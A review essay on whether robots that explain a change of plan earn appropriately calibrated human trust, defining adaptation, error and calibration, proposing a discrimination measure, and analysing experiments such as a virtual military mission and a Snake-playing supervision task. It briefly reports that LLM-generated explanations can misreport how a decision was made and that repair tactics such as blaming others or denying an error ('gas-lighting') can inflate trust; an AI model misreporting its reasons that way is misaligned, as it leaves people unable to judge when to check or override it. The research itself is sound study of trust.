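# Do Robots That Explain a Change of Behaviour Earn the Right Amount of Trust?

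## What it means for a robot to change its behaviour and explain why

Human-robot collaboration is work that a person and a robot share, each depending on what the other does. Researchers study it in assembly, search and rescue, and military teams. A robot that plans for itself is harder to predict than one that repeats a fixed programme, because it may change its route, the order of its tasks or its priorities during the job. Designers can make such a robot announce the change and explain why, and researchers have run a number of experiments on how this affects the person's trust.

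*Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and Luo, 2021) describes an arrangement in which a robot brings parts and tools and clears the work area while a person does the skilled work of assembling the parts. Suppose that for two weeks such a robot has brought a worker the heavy side panels of a cabinet first and the small brackets last. The worker has formed a mental model of the robot, meaning a working idea of how it decides and what it will do next, and has laid out the bench to suit. Then one morning the robot brings the brackets first. The worker's mental model failed to predict this, and nothing in the robot's movements shows why the order changed.

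### Where a change comes from

The switch to brackets is an adaptation if the robot changed its plan, its priorities or its way of acting in response to the surroundings, the partner or something it has learned. *Responsible Personalisation*, a 2026 paper on robots that tailor themselves to their users, defines adaptation similarly and adds that a robot can adapt without modelling any particular individual. For example, a robot that lowers its voice in a noisy room is responding to the room. *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* (2026) sorts the needs for adaptation by what triggers them. The trigger matters a good deal to the worker at the bench, because several different triggers could have caused the robot to switch to brackets.

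Perhaps the surroundings changed, and a pallet now blocks the panels. Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) built a military version of this situation in *The Journey or the Destination*. Participants trained with a virtual four-legged robot that led them across a bridge to a supply drop. In the actual mission, the river had dried up, and the robot turned off the planned route towards the riverbed before the participants could see the river.

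A robot may also change its behaviour because its reading of its partner has changed. For example, when a worker picks up the screwdriver that fits the brackets, the robot may infer what the worker will do next. *Goal Inference Improves Objective and Perceived Performance in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) compares three ways of handling such information in an online game where a person and a robot divide a set of tasks. A fixed robot computes the best division of labour once and keeps to it, removing only the tasks the person has already done. A reactive robot recomputes the division each time the person reaches a goal. A predictive robot receives the person's goal before the person reaches it. It can therefore change course before the person finishes the current action, which probably makes it the hardest of the three for an observer to follow.

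Learning can also change a robot's behaviour, but more slowly. Nemlekar and colleagues note that some workers like to do the difficult actions first and others leave them to the end, and they try to apply a preference learned in one task to another. Suppose two robots both bring the brackets first this morning, one because it has learned that its worker puts off the heavy lifting and the other because it is avoiding a pallet. They look identical today, but the first will bring the brackets first tomorrow as well, whereas the second will go back to the panels once somebody moves the pallet.

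A conflict between instructions is different in kind, because the robot has to rank one goal above another, and a person who knew every relevant fact might still disagree with the ranking. The supervisor may want the brackets fitted early to help the next station, while the worker has asked for panels. In the firefighting game that Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed in *When Robots Say No*, the robot declines a player's call for help for 30 seconds because it is leading somebody else out of the building, which the player can't see. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, consider robots that must weigh a faster route against a safer one.

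Finally, the robot may be recovering from a fault. It may have fetched something lighter because its gripper slipped twice on a panel. *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) reports a scheme that separates errors the plan already allows for, where the robot backtracks and reaches the same goal another way, from errors that require a new plan. In both cases, the new behaviour is a sensible response to something that went wrong.

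These causes overlap, as *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems* notes. If a panel is blocked, the worker may start with brackets instead, and the robot may mistake this improvisation for a preference and learn it.

At that point both partners are changing, which van Zoelen, van den Bosch and colleagues call co-adaptation in *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* (2021). In co-adaptation, person and robot change their behaviour or their mental models at the same time, in response to changes in the task or the team, while they work together. The researchers' example is also from assembly. A robot arm holds up a heavy part so that a person can adjust its underside, but the person hangs back, afraid of being crushed. The robot responds to the hesitation by turning the part over, the person adapts their own routine, and trust grows. The researchers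 add that trust may grow too far if the person then climbs on top of a part that the arm cannot hold under the extra weight.

*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) turns the idea into something a robot can compute. A person and a robot carry a table together, and the robot does not know how willing the person is to adopt a new way of doing it. To find out, the robot first moves straight ahead and observes whether the person follows or keeps pushing the joystick to the left. If the person follows, the robot guides the pair towards the better way of doing the task; otherwise, it adapts its own actions. Someone who did not know why the robot made that first move could easily take it for a mistake.

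Van Zoelen and colleagues describe co-adaptation as happening over seconds or minutes, often not deliberately, so the partners themselves may not notice they have adapted. This also limits what a robot can explain, because it can give reasons only for what its software registers as a change.

### Adaptation and error

Errors and adaptations are different things, though they can occur together. Honig and Oron-Gilad, who reviewed 52 studies of how people deal with robot failures, distinguish faults, errors and failures. A fault is whatever puts the system into a bad state, such as poor lighting. The error is the bad state, say in the face recognition, and the failure is the degraded behaviour that follows. "Adaptation" describes where a change came from, while "error" means that something has gone wrong inside the system. If the robot's vision software mistakes a shadow for a pallet and the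 robot switches to brackets as a result, the switch is an adaptation even though an error caused it.

*Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot error as a misalignment between the user's mental model and what the robot does, and Honig and Oron-Gilad count merely perceived failures as failures. These definitions are reasonable for studying people's reactions, but they make every unexplained adaptation an error, and a few reassuring words could then remove the error without changing anything the robot does. Judging whether a robot deserves trust requires a standard that doesn't depend on the user's perception, namely whether the change suited the task and the situation.

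An observer's view can be far from that standard, as it was for some customers of a coffee robot that Stiber and colleagues ran for about three weeks in a university hallway. Its 49 customers encountered 43 errors and reacted visibly to nearly all of them, but some also mistook correct behaviour for errors. For example, the arm gripped the cups tightly because its designers wanted a reliable hold, and it took two cups at a time so that a full one would not be too hot. One customer, watching the arm fetch the coffee capsule before the cup, said, "I don't trust it because ... I want to put the cup on first." The robot had not changed its routine but had only worked in an order that the customer would not have chosen, which is almost exactly the cabinet worker's situation.

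People can also make the opposite mistake and take a failure for a decision. Van der Woerdt and Haselager (2019), in *When robots appear to have a mind*, showed 63 people videos of a small humanoid robot failing at simple tasks. In one version it lost its grip on a toy giraffe on the way to a box; in the other it grasped the giraffe properly and threw it away. Viewers credited the robot with more agency, meaning the capacity to pursue goals at least partly on its own, after failures like the throw (2.80 on a five-point scale) than after failures like the drop (2.12). A software fault could produce the same throw, and viewers could not tell the difference. Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia (2026), in *Helping or watching it happen*, point out that users have to infer causes from the behaviour they can observe, so the difference between an error and an intended action is often unclear to them.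 Training does not remove the difficulty, since even roboticists often cannot trace a symptom to its cause, according to Honig and Oron-Gilad.

### What the change puts at risk

Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on the robot when the outcome is uncertain and something is at stake. This wording is adapted from a 1995 definition by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who described trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See on which much of this field draws, instead calls trust an attitude, mainly to distinguish it from reliance, which is whether the person goes along with the robot, checks it or takes over. Workload, self-confidence and lack of time can all make reliance differ from trust. A worker may trust the robot and still check every part because the supervisor insists, or distrust it and still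 accept its help because the panels are too heavy to lift alone. In the firefighting game of Webb and colleagues, players cannot put out some of the fires without the robot, so they have to call it whether or not they trust it.

Perceived trustworthiness is a person's rating of the robot on three qualities: ability, benevolence (good will) and integrity (honesty and keeping to shared aims). The brackets could lower any of the three ratings. The worker may conclude that the robot has lost track of the build (ability), that it now puts the line's output before the worker's back (benevolence), or that it has dropped a plan they had agreed on (integrity). It is debatable whether good will and honesty are the right words for a machine. Kox and colleagues (2025) grant that artificial agents have no intentions of their own and that their choices reflect their developers' priorities. But they keep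 the terms because they expect that, when robots have more authority to decide, people will judge them on more than competence.

Overtrust is trusting a robot more than its performance warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Undertrust, which they call distrust, is trusting a robot less than its performance warrants. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Trust calibration is the process by which trust comes to match what the robot can do in a given situation.

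Adaptation makes trust harder to calibrate, because calibration depends on experience. Over two weeks of panels, the worker learned a rule that the robot no longer follows. Those weeks may still be good evidence that the robot picks the right parts and does not drop them, but a worker who does not know why the robot changed cannot tell how much of that evidence still applies. According to Lee and See, people rely on trust most when a system is too complex to understand fully and the situation calls for adaptive behaviour that no procedure can specify in advance. Past behaviour is also the weakest guide to the robot's next move under those conditions.

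People gradually update their mental models of a robot as they gain experience with it. About 43% of the coffee robot's returning customers had seen it fail and then reacted when it worked, with remarks such as "oh it worked this time". They had come to expect the error, and then had to revise that expectation too.

How strongly a person reacts to the change depends partly on what they thought they had delegated. In their 2024 paper, Kox and colleagues distinguish between delegating single actions, set procedures and goals. A worker who asked for "panels, then brackets" sees the change as a breach of the instructions, but one who asked the robot to keep the bench supplied sees it as another way to meet the same goal, as long as the parts keep coming.

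A trust violation is any event that lowers trust, whether or not the robot made an error. Kox and colleagues imagine a drone that rightly changes course to avoid a collision but doesn't inform its operator, who finds the manoeuvre inappropriate, loses trust in the drone and takes manual control. They also state that a fall in trust is healthy when the robot's performance has actually got worse, so preventing every violation would be the wrong aim.

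### What counts as an explanation

An explanation of intention is a message in which a robot states what it is about to do, or has begun to do, and why. "I am bringing the brackets first because a pallet is blocking the panels" is an explanation, but "Bringing brackets" is only a status update because it gives no reason. The robot in the riverbed study gave both kinds of message. Most only named its next move, such as a left turn, but where it left the planned route, it added that a faster way had opened because the river had dried up. Knowing the reason helps the listener predict what the robot will do later. In the first example, the robot should go back to bringing the panels first once the pallet is gone.

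It is less obvious how much of a reason the robot must give. When the robot in the firefighting game declines to help, it says "I'm busy" in one version of the message and that it must first help someone leave the building in the other. Being busy is a reason of a sort, but it could equally mean that the robot is rescuing someone or recharging its battery.

Webb and colleagues list apology, promise, denial and explanation as the principal strategies of trust repair, the attempt to restore trust after a violation. An apology expresses regret, and so implies that something went wrong. *Explanations and trust* (2023) observes that this may not suit unexpected behaviour, since the behaviour may not be an error. If a robot says sorry for avoiding a pallet, the worker may think a correct decision was a mistake. A promise commits the robot to future conduct, which is risky for a machine built to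 adapt. A robot that promises to do panels first from now on will break that promise the next time it has to avoid a pallet. In the experiment in *Robot Broken Promise* (2023), a broken promise reduced trust more than a general apology did. Unlike the other strategies, an explanation also makes sense before any violation has occurred.

Robots can also signal without words. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) uses "legibility" for movement that makes the robot's goal clear to an onlooker, and "explainability" for the robot's ability to communicate the reasons behind its decisions. An arm that swings early and plainly towards the bracket bin, or a head that turns to it, shows the worker what the robot will do next, but not that a pallet is the cause. Legibility and explainability are both part of transparency, which is how much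 the person can know about the robot's state, reasons and plans.

A stated reason can also be false. Mazzola and colleagues warn that explanations generated by large language models may be convincing and still misreport how the system reached its decision. Even a true explanation may mislead. Robb, Liu and Hastie (2023) found that some explanations of a robot's failed mission, when they lacked context, left people with misplaced confidence. The worker who hears about the pallet will probably feel easier about the brackets whether or not there is a pallet. A rise in trust after an explanation is therefore weak evidence that people trust the robot the right amount. Experiments need to test whether hearing a robot's reasons makes people more willing to go along with a change when it is right, and to check the robot or take over when it is wrong.

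## How appropriate trust is defined and measured

The argument for having a robot explain a change of behaviour has four premises. The first is that the person does not know what caused the change, and the second is that the explanation gives the cause. The third is that the person can judge whether the stated cause is true and whether it is a good enough reason. The fourth is that the person then acts on that judgement by going along with the robot, checking it or taking over. If all four hold, explanations should lead people to rely on the robot in the right cases, but any of them can fail.

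Explanations should matter most when the robot is new to the worker or the worker can't see what caused the change. A worker who saw a colleague park the pallet in front of the panels learns nothing from being told about it, and someone who has worked beside the robot for a year may predict its detours without an explanation.

The explanation may also give the wrong cause. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on AI advice, points out that either the advice or its explanation can be correct while the other is wrong. A robot could likewise be right to leave the panels alone but give the wrong reason.

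The weakest premise is probably that people can judge the robot's reason. If the robot mistakes a shadow for a pallet, it will report a pallet in the same words it would use for a real one. The message tells the worker where to look, but that helps only if the worker can see the panels or has time to walk over. People who can't check the reason may rely on how convincing the message sounds. Lee, Pruitt and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive sensitivity*, note that people often trust an AI system more when it reports high confidence, even if it is inaccurate. More detail does not reliably help. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, cite an experiment in which extra information about a system made people worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because it overloaded them. Even a true reason can be a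 poor one for changing behaviour, for example when the worker could push the pallet aside in ten seconds.

Finally, people's reliance on a system may not match their judgement of it, because workload or lack of time can prevent them from acting on that judgement, or because the task may give them no choice. Wischnewski and colleagues contrast tasks in which people can accept or reject each piece of advice with tasks such as autonomous driving, where they must accept or reject the whole system. A passenger may see that a detour is a mistake but be unable to refuse it without rejecting the system altogether.

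### Calibration, resolution and justified trust

Researchers disagree about how to define appropriate trust (Mehrotra, 2023, *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*). Lee and See (2004) separate calibration from resolution. Resolution is how closely a person's trust follows differences in capability, and it is poor when a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in trust. A worker can have good calibration but poor resolution. Suppose the robot's changes are right about 70% of the time, more often on bright mornings and less often when dust covers the camera. A worker who is 70% confident in it every day is well calibrated on average, but too confident when the camera is dusty.

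Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific. With high functional specificity, a person judges each of the robot's functions separately, and might trust its grip but doubt its vision. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the robot's capability changes from moment to moment. Explaining a single change of behaviour could increase both kinds of specificity, because the worker learns which function produced the change and under what circumstances.

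They also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it operates) and purpose (why its designers built it). What the robot did with the panels over two weeks is evidence about performance, while "a pallet is blocking the panels" is mainly about process. People use one kind of information to infer another, and they lose trust when an inference conflicts with what they observe. A worker who is told about a pallet but sees none may therefore trust the robot less than if it had given no explanation.

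How much people trust automation is a poor guide to how well they supervise it. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment that measured people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high on complacency detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the situation, though they say the idea needs more research.

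Lee and See describe how trust should match capability. *Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) adds ways for a robot to address a mismatch over months or years. In its model, each partner predicts how trustworthy the other will be and corrects the prediction after each encounter. The robot can raise trust that is too low (repair) or lower trust that is too high (dampening). To dampen trust, it might warn that it could perform badly in the current conditions, ask for help, or show its partner what a failure looks like. Dampening makes sense after a lucky success or a mistake that nobody noticed.

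The robot in this model also tries to predict when its behaviour will violate its partner's expectations. If it predicts a violation, it can lower those expectations beforehand, but if it misses one, it has to repair the damage afterwards. If it warns of a violation that never comes, it has needlessly lowered its partner's expectations, and trust may fall over time. Announcing the brackets before fetching them fits the model well, since a robot that expects the new order to surprise the worker can say so in advance.

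Each exchange also adds to or draws on what de Visser and colleagues call relationship equity, a store of goodwill that affects how the partner interprets the next violation. Goodwill can keep a team from overreacting to one morning of poor performance, but it could equally reduce a loss of trust that the robot deserves. Their list of repair methods includes blaming somebody else and "gas-lighting", which here means stating that no error occurred. Both could raise trust when it ought to fall. De Visser and colleagues deliberately leave open how to measure trust, so their model alone is not enough to determine whether an explanation improved calibration.

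Mazzola and colleagues set a stricter standard, which they call justified trust. The robot's capabilities must meet people's expectations, and the robot must communicate enough for people to understand its behaviour. A worker who knows from long experience that the robot is nearly always right may rely on it to exactly the right degree without knowing how it decides. That worker's trust is calibrated but, by this standard, not fully justified. The difference matters in unfamiliar conditions, where a worker who understands the robot might foresee errors that its track record would not predict. Mazzola and colleagues argue for this standard in a position paper and do not test it.

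### Telling sound changes from unsound ones

For an experiment, the standard has to become a number. Call a change sound if it suits the task and the situation, and unsound if it does not. Then:

**discrimination = P(relies | change is sound) − P(relies | change is unsound)**

Appropriate trust can be measured as the share of sound changes that a person accepts minus the share of unsound changes they accept. A person who accepts every sound change and no unsound ones scores 1. Someone who accepts both kinds at the same rate scores 0, whether they always accept, never accept or choose at random.

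Studies of AI advice already measure the rates needed to calculate discrimination. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI tools for lawyers, measures appropriate reliance by how often people accept correct output and how often they catch incorrect output. Adding those two rates and subtracting 1 gives discrimination. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) instead measures over-reliance, the share of incorrect advice that users switch to, and under-reliance, the share of correct advice that they decline to switch to. Subtracting both shares from 1 also gives discrimination, for cases where users could switch.

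In an invented example, a robot changes its plan 100 times, and 70 of the changes are sound and 30 unsound. Each time, the worker either accepts the change or stops it. The decision is correct if the worker accepts a sound change or stops an unsound one.

| Robot (invented figures) | Reliance on sound changes | Reliance on unsound changes | Correct decisions out of 100 | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
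| Silent | 50% | 50% | 35 + 15 = 50 | 0 |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 90% | 63 + 3 = 66 | 0 |
| Informative explanation | 90% | 20% | 63 + 24 = 87 | 0.7 |

With the persuasive explanation, the worker relies on the robot more but is no better at telling a sound change from an unsound one. The explanation still looks successful because the team makes 16 more correct decisions, and scores on a trust questionnaire would presumably rise too. The whole gain in correct decisions comes from the robot being right most of the time, and a worker who accepted every change without listening would have made 70 correct decisions. If only 30 of the 100 changes were sound, the persuasive explanation would cut correct decisions from 50 to 34, while the informative one would still produce 83.

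Better team results do not show that trust is better calibrated, at least when the robot is usually right. If the robot is always right, discrimination is undefined, because there are no unsound changes from which to calculate its second term.

The formula is crude in that it counts accepting a wrongly chosen bracket the same as accepting a dangerous swing of the arm. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to this kind of right-or-wrong scoring. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and seeks the best expected payoff. They divide the payoff that people lose into a part due to following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and a part due to following it in the wrong cases. Measuring payoffs gives little weight to mistakes with minor consequences. The comparison is also fairer to the worker,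 since nobody can spot an unsound change without some sign that it is unsound. The simple difference is easier to calculate and understand, but an experimenter who uses it should report how serious each kind of mistake would be.

Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, raise a deeper objection. Calibration assumes that somebody knows the correct answer, that the standard of correctness does not change, and that the options and goals are fixed in advance. They imagine a hiker caught in fog who asks an AI tool for advice. The tool recommends the left path as the shorter one, which it is, but the path has no trees for shelter. The storm worsens, and the hiker slips and injures their head. It is hard to say whether the hiker trusted the tool correctly, and that seems the wrong question, since waiting or turning back might have been better than either path.

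This objection holds for some adaptations. When the supervisor wants brackets and the worker wants panels, somebody has to decide whose instruction counts before anyone can judge whether the robot was right to switch. An explanation may even change the standard, if it persuades the worker that the next station's needs come first. But Benk and Sokol accept calibration for well-defined problems, and a blocked panel or a dried-up river is close enough to one. Experimenters can use the formula in those cases, and also when goals conflict, provided they have first fixed and announced the ranking.

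### Questionnaires, ratings during the task and behaviour

Most researchers begin by asking people how much they trust the system. At least 16 of the 96 calibration studies that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed used one questionnaire, the Trust in Automation Scale, and others used anything from established scales to a single improvised question. Questionnaires are easy to run and can detect a loss of confidence that has not yet changed anyone's behaviour, but they measure only how much people trust the system, not whether that trust is appropriate.

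*Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a strong positive correlation between people's trust in a robot and their satisfaction with its explanations, under all three kinds of explanation tested. The correlation could be just as strong for a robot whose explanations were wrong. It could also arise because people who already trust a robot rate its explanations more generously.

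Wischnewski and colleagues excluded from their survey any study that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because nobody can judge whether the extra trust is appropriate without information on the system's ability. Among the studies they kept, the most common method tests whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one, but people can pass this test while trusting both too much. Some researchers instead correlate trust with capability, which shows whether the two move together but not whether people overreact to changes in capability.

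Another 18 papers compared what people did with what they should have done. In one experiment, participants looked for dangerous vehicles in a set of images and could check each image themselves or leave it to an automated aid. The researchers used the aid's reliability to work out how many images a participant should hand over. In one condition, handing over 18 images counted as overtrust and handing over 10 counted as undertrust. As Wischnewski and colleagues note, a participant might also have handed over images just to save work.

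Trust ratings can come closer to measuring calibration if people give them case by case. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in Britain each judge 15 predictions from a system that classifies skin lesions, then compared their ratings with how well the system had done on those cases. The only form of introduction that reliably affected calibration warned people that slightly blurring or rotating an image could change the prediction a great deal, and it did so only in the case-by-case ratings. People did not become better calibrated as they worked through the 15 cases. They also had trouble separating their trust in a prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy, which suggests that more finely worded questions will not necessarily measure different things. Participants were judging predictions on a screen rather than a moving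 robot, but there is no obvious reason why they would find these concepts easier to separate when working with a robot.

A single rating at the end also doesn't show when trust changed. In *Anytime Trust Rating Dynamics in a Human-Robot Interaction Task*, Dekarske, Bales and colleagues (2024) gave 65 people a slider for rating their trust at any time while they directed a robot arm in a simulated space station. The arm ran on one of two named algorithms, one that always put the cargo in the right place and one that did so only half the time. Participants said afterwards that the robot's performance had changed their trust. But the timing of their ratings depended mainly on how far the arm had got with its task, and very little on whether it had succeeded or how much they trusted it. If someone gives a rating just after an explanation, the timing may therefore be due to the robot having just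 finished something.

Measuring trust repeatedly is still valuable because feelings and expectations can recover at different speeds. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tracked trust through construction-style tasks. After an error, the robot's expressions made participants feel better about the interaction but only partly restored their belief in the robot's reliability. Participants became less willing to reallocate work after as few as two errors.

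Behaviour is closer to what matters in a workplace, but common behavioural measures can mislead too. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure shows whether people relied on the AI appropriately. Someone who agrees with correct advice may have weighed it carefully or already thought the same. For this reason, 20 of the 22 experiments had people decide before they saw the advice and then let them revise their answer. A robot experiment could do the same by asking the worker, before the robot moves, which part should come next.

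When researchers do measure appropriate reliance this way, explanations have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis list two common types among the interventions that had no effect: explanations that give examples and explanations that show which features drove a prediction. They also note that explanations have often caused over-reliance.

According to *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025), computational models of trust in robots usually learn from questionnaires and seldom from other signs of trust, such as reaction times or bodily responses.

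### The Snake experiment

In *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) used a questionnaire and a behavioural measure on the same people and got conflicting results. Sixty participants supervised a small robot on treads as it drove across three picture maps, each about a metre square. They pressed a button whenever it entered a water square on a map of Egypt, a comet square on a map of space, or a street square on a map of a city. At the same time they played Snake, a video game in which the player steers a growing chain and loses by hitting a wall or the chain itself. They could not pause the game, so watching the robot was likely to hurt their play. Rosenthal and Carter treated fast, successful play as a sign of "neglect tolerance", the willingness to leave the robot to its work.

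Each participant saw one run without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error, in random order. The experimenter changed the coloured tape on the robot's back between runs so that participants would believe they were watching three different robots. Half of the participants heard only which squares to report. The other half also heard that the robot "is programmed to avoid" those squares, and that they should press the button if it entered one anyway.

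Over the whole experiment, the explanation made no significant difference to people's play, but its effect depended on the map, both for key presses (p = 0.045) and for lost games (p = 0.014). On the first two maps, people who had heard the explanation pressed more keys and lost fewer games than those who hadn't. By the third map, the groups were about level. Rosenthal and Carter conclude that an explanation helps people while a robot is new, and that they then learn the same thing by watching.

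That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The differences between the groups on individual maps were not statistically significant. Everyone also saw the maps in the same order, so the effect may have faded because of something about the third map.

The questionnaires did not show the early difference. After each run, participants rated the robot on 15 questions, and their ratings of trust, dependability and reliability were lower when it had made an error. This contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that the surveys did not register errors. The explanation had no overall effect on the ratings and mattered mainly when participants judged whether the robot had malfunctioned. Those who had heard the explanation and then saw an error gave higher ratings of malfunction than those who saw no error, while those who saw an error without the explanation fell in between. This makes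 sense because only participants who heard the explanation had been told that the robot should have stayed out of the water.

It is harder to say whether the lighter supervision was appropriate. The robot broke its stated rule in two out of three runs, which gave people little reason to watch it less. But they reported its errors quickly and accurately with or without the explanation, so looking away more seems to have done no harm, though the reporting task may have been too easy to reveal any. The explanation also described a standing rule rather than a change of plan. Participants had no control over the robot, since pressing the button made the computer beep but did not stop the robot.

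### What a decisive experiment needs

An experiment on whether explanations improve trust calibration needs both sound and unsound changes of behaviour, and the experimenter must decide which are which before anyone takes part. The unsound changes must come with the explanations the robot would really give. If the experimenter writes good reasons for the sound changes and weak ones for the unsound changes, participants can score well by judging only the quality of the explanations. For example, a robot that mistakes a shadow for a pallet should report a pallet. Participants should be able to find out that there is no pallet, and checking should take a realistic amount of time.

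Participants also need a real choice to accept the robot's change, check it or overrule it. Each option must have consequences, since people who lose nothing by checking will check everything. Each person should face several changes of both kinds, because a rate calculated from one or two decisions is mostly noise. Trust ratings are worth collecting too, preferably before participants learn how the change turned out.

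Finally, a comparison group has to see the same changes without an explanation, as in Kox and colleagues' riverbed mission, because people can sometimes spot an unsound change for themselves, for example from a clear path to the panels or an odd movement of the arm. If discrimination is 0.7 in the group that hears explanations and 0.6 in the group that hears none, the explanations account for only 0.1.

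## Experiments comparing explained and unexplained changes

An explanation can sometimes reduce the loss of trust that follows an unexpected change. Kox and colleagues (2024) showed this with a robot that left its agreed route. Webb and colleagues (2025) found that when a robot declined to help, giving a reason did little to reduce the immediate loss of trust but helped trust recover further afterwards. Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interactions*, found that a robot's reasons made no significant difference when it came too close to people, whereas asking their permission did. Only Kox and colleagues included a change that turned out badly, so their experiment comes closest to testing whether explanations improve the calibration of trust.

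### The dried-up river

Kox and colleagues sent 82 people, mostly university students, on a virtual mission with a robot partner to collect supplies that a helicopter would drop at a set time. The robot had to find the fastest safe route and cover the participant from all sides. The participant had to stay close to the robot and count red and blue barrels, which stood for possible bombs. Everyone first watched a video of the route, and the researchers told them to follow it strictly because it had been agreed with the pilot. In a training mission, the robot followed this route exactly.

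In the actual mission, the robot turned off towards the riverbed. For half of the participants, it gave spoken updates during both missions, and at the turn it gave the dried-up river as its reason. For the other half, it made the same turn but never spoke. Participants noticed the change. They rated how closely the robot had kept to the plan at 6.3 out of 7 for the training mission and 3.8 for the actual one.

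On-screen text then announced the outcome. Half of each group read that the river had indeed dried up and the team had arrived two minutes early. The other half read that the river had not fully dried up, quicksand blocked the way, and the team had missed the drop. This made four groups of 20 or 21 people each.

The mission froze four times so that participants could rate the robot's ability, benevolence and integrity on a 7-point scale.

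| Moment in the mission | Average rating, all participants | Talking robot's lead over silent robot |
|---|---|---|
| Before the robot left the route | 5.1 | not significant |
| Just after it left the route | 4.6 | 1.2 |
| Just before the outcome | 4.6 | 1.0 |
| After the outcome | 4.5 | 0.8 |

Ratings of the talking robot stayed stable when it left the route, so the average fell because ratings of the silent robot did. Those must have dropped by nearly a full point, since the average fell by about half a point. The talking robot's higher trust ratings came from its scores for ability and integrity. The explanation had no clear effect on ratings of benevolence, probably because nothing in the mission gave participants a reason to doubt the robot's good will. People who heard the updates reported no more workload than those who didn't, and they counted the barrels just as well.

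The outcome affected the final ratings more than the explanation did. Robots that had succeeded scored 1.6 points higher than robots that had failed. Kox and colleagues had expected failure to reduce trust more in the silent robot, since its partners already trusted it less. They tested for a three-way interaction, which would mean that the outcome changed the ratings by a different amount depending on whether the robot had explained itself, and found none (p = 0.445). The two robots' ratings fell by similar amounts after failure and rose by similar amounts after success.

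The smaller differences call for caution. Before the robot had even left the route, people who were going to read about a success rated its benevolence higher than people who were going to read about a failure. Chance must have put slightly more generous raters in the success groups, which can easily happen with about 20 people in each.

### When the stated reason was wrong

Half of the people who heard the explanation later learned that it was wrong, because the river had not fully dried up. In that case the talking robot had both chosen a bad route and misreported the state of the river, while the silent robot had only chosen a bad route. The talking robot still kept its advantage.

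Kox and colleagues also compared the talking robot that failed with the silent robot that succeeded, and found no significant difference between their final ratings (p = 0.138). People probably did trust the silent robot more in this comparison, but the experiment was too small to confirm it, so the finding doesn't show that a good explanation is worth as much as a good result. The silent robot's average was about 0.8 points higher, which is the effect of the outcome (1.6) minus the talking robot's overall lead (0.8). That overall lead was equally large and was statistically significant, but it was based on all 82 participants, while this comparison included only about 40.

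The discrimination measure requires decisions, and these participants made none. A rough substitute is how much higher they rated the robot when its change of route was sound than when it was unsound. If the explanation had improved calibration, this difference should have been larger for the robot that explained itself, but it was not. Before the outcome, the explanation supported trust in a robot that was about to fail just as it did in one that was about to succeed. The participants can hardly be blamed for this, since the robot gave the same message in both cases and they could not check the river themselves.

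The final ratings are harder to judge. A robot that gives its reasons is arguably a better partner even when a reason is wrong, because the person may be able to check it next time. One failure is also weak evidence of how often a robot will fail. To say that people overtrusted the robot that explained itself, we would need to know how reliable it was over many missions, and it made only one unplanned turn. The experiment does show that the explanation raised trust by a similar amount whether or not the robot was right.

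The silent robot's partners also learned about the riverbed, from the text about the outcome. By the last rating, both groups could work out why the robot had changed course, but the talking robot was still rated 0.8 points higher, so understanding the reason cannot explain the whole advantage. People seem to have given the robot some credit for telling them at the time.

Participants may also have trusted the explaining robot more simply because it talked, since it gave updates throughout and the other robot never spoke. Kox and colleagues reply that the updates made no difference to trust in the training mission, where nothing unexpected happened. That answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that giving a reason for the turn made the difference, because the talking robot also announced the turn. A robot that said only "right turn" at that point might have kept some of the trust.

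In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026), 54 people solved shape puzzles with a physical robot arm that sometimes froze, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip it. In one condition, the robot carried on as if nothing had happened. In a second, it apologised, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix any problem. In a third, it named the fault, apologised and, where necessary, corrected it. Participants rated both robots that acknowledged the failure above the one that did not, particularly after misplaced pieces and failed grips, although the second robot's apology gave no reason for the failure. The study tested failures rather than adaptations, but its results suggest that part of the benefit people attribute to explanations comes from the robot showing that it has noticed a problem.

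Another limitation of the river mission is that participants had to follow the robot, which could not wait for them, so anyone who thought the detour was a mistake could not act on that opinion. Kox and colleagues add that depending on a robot may itself affect trust, since people who feel less competent tend to accept a robot's recommendations more readily, including when they should not.

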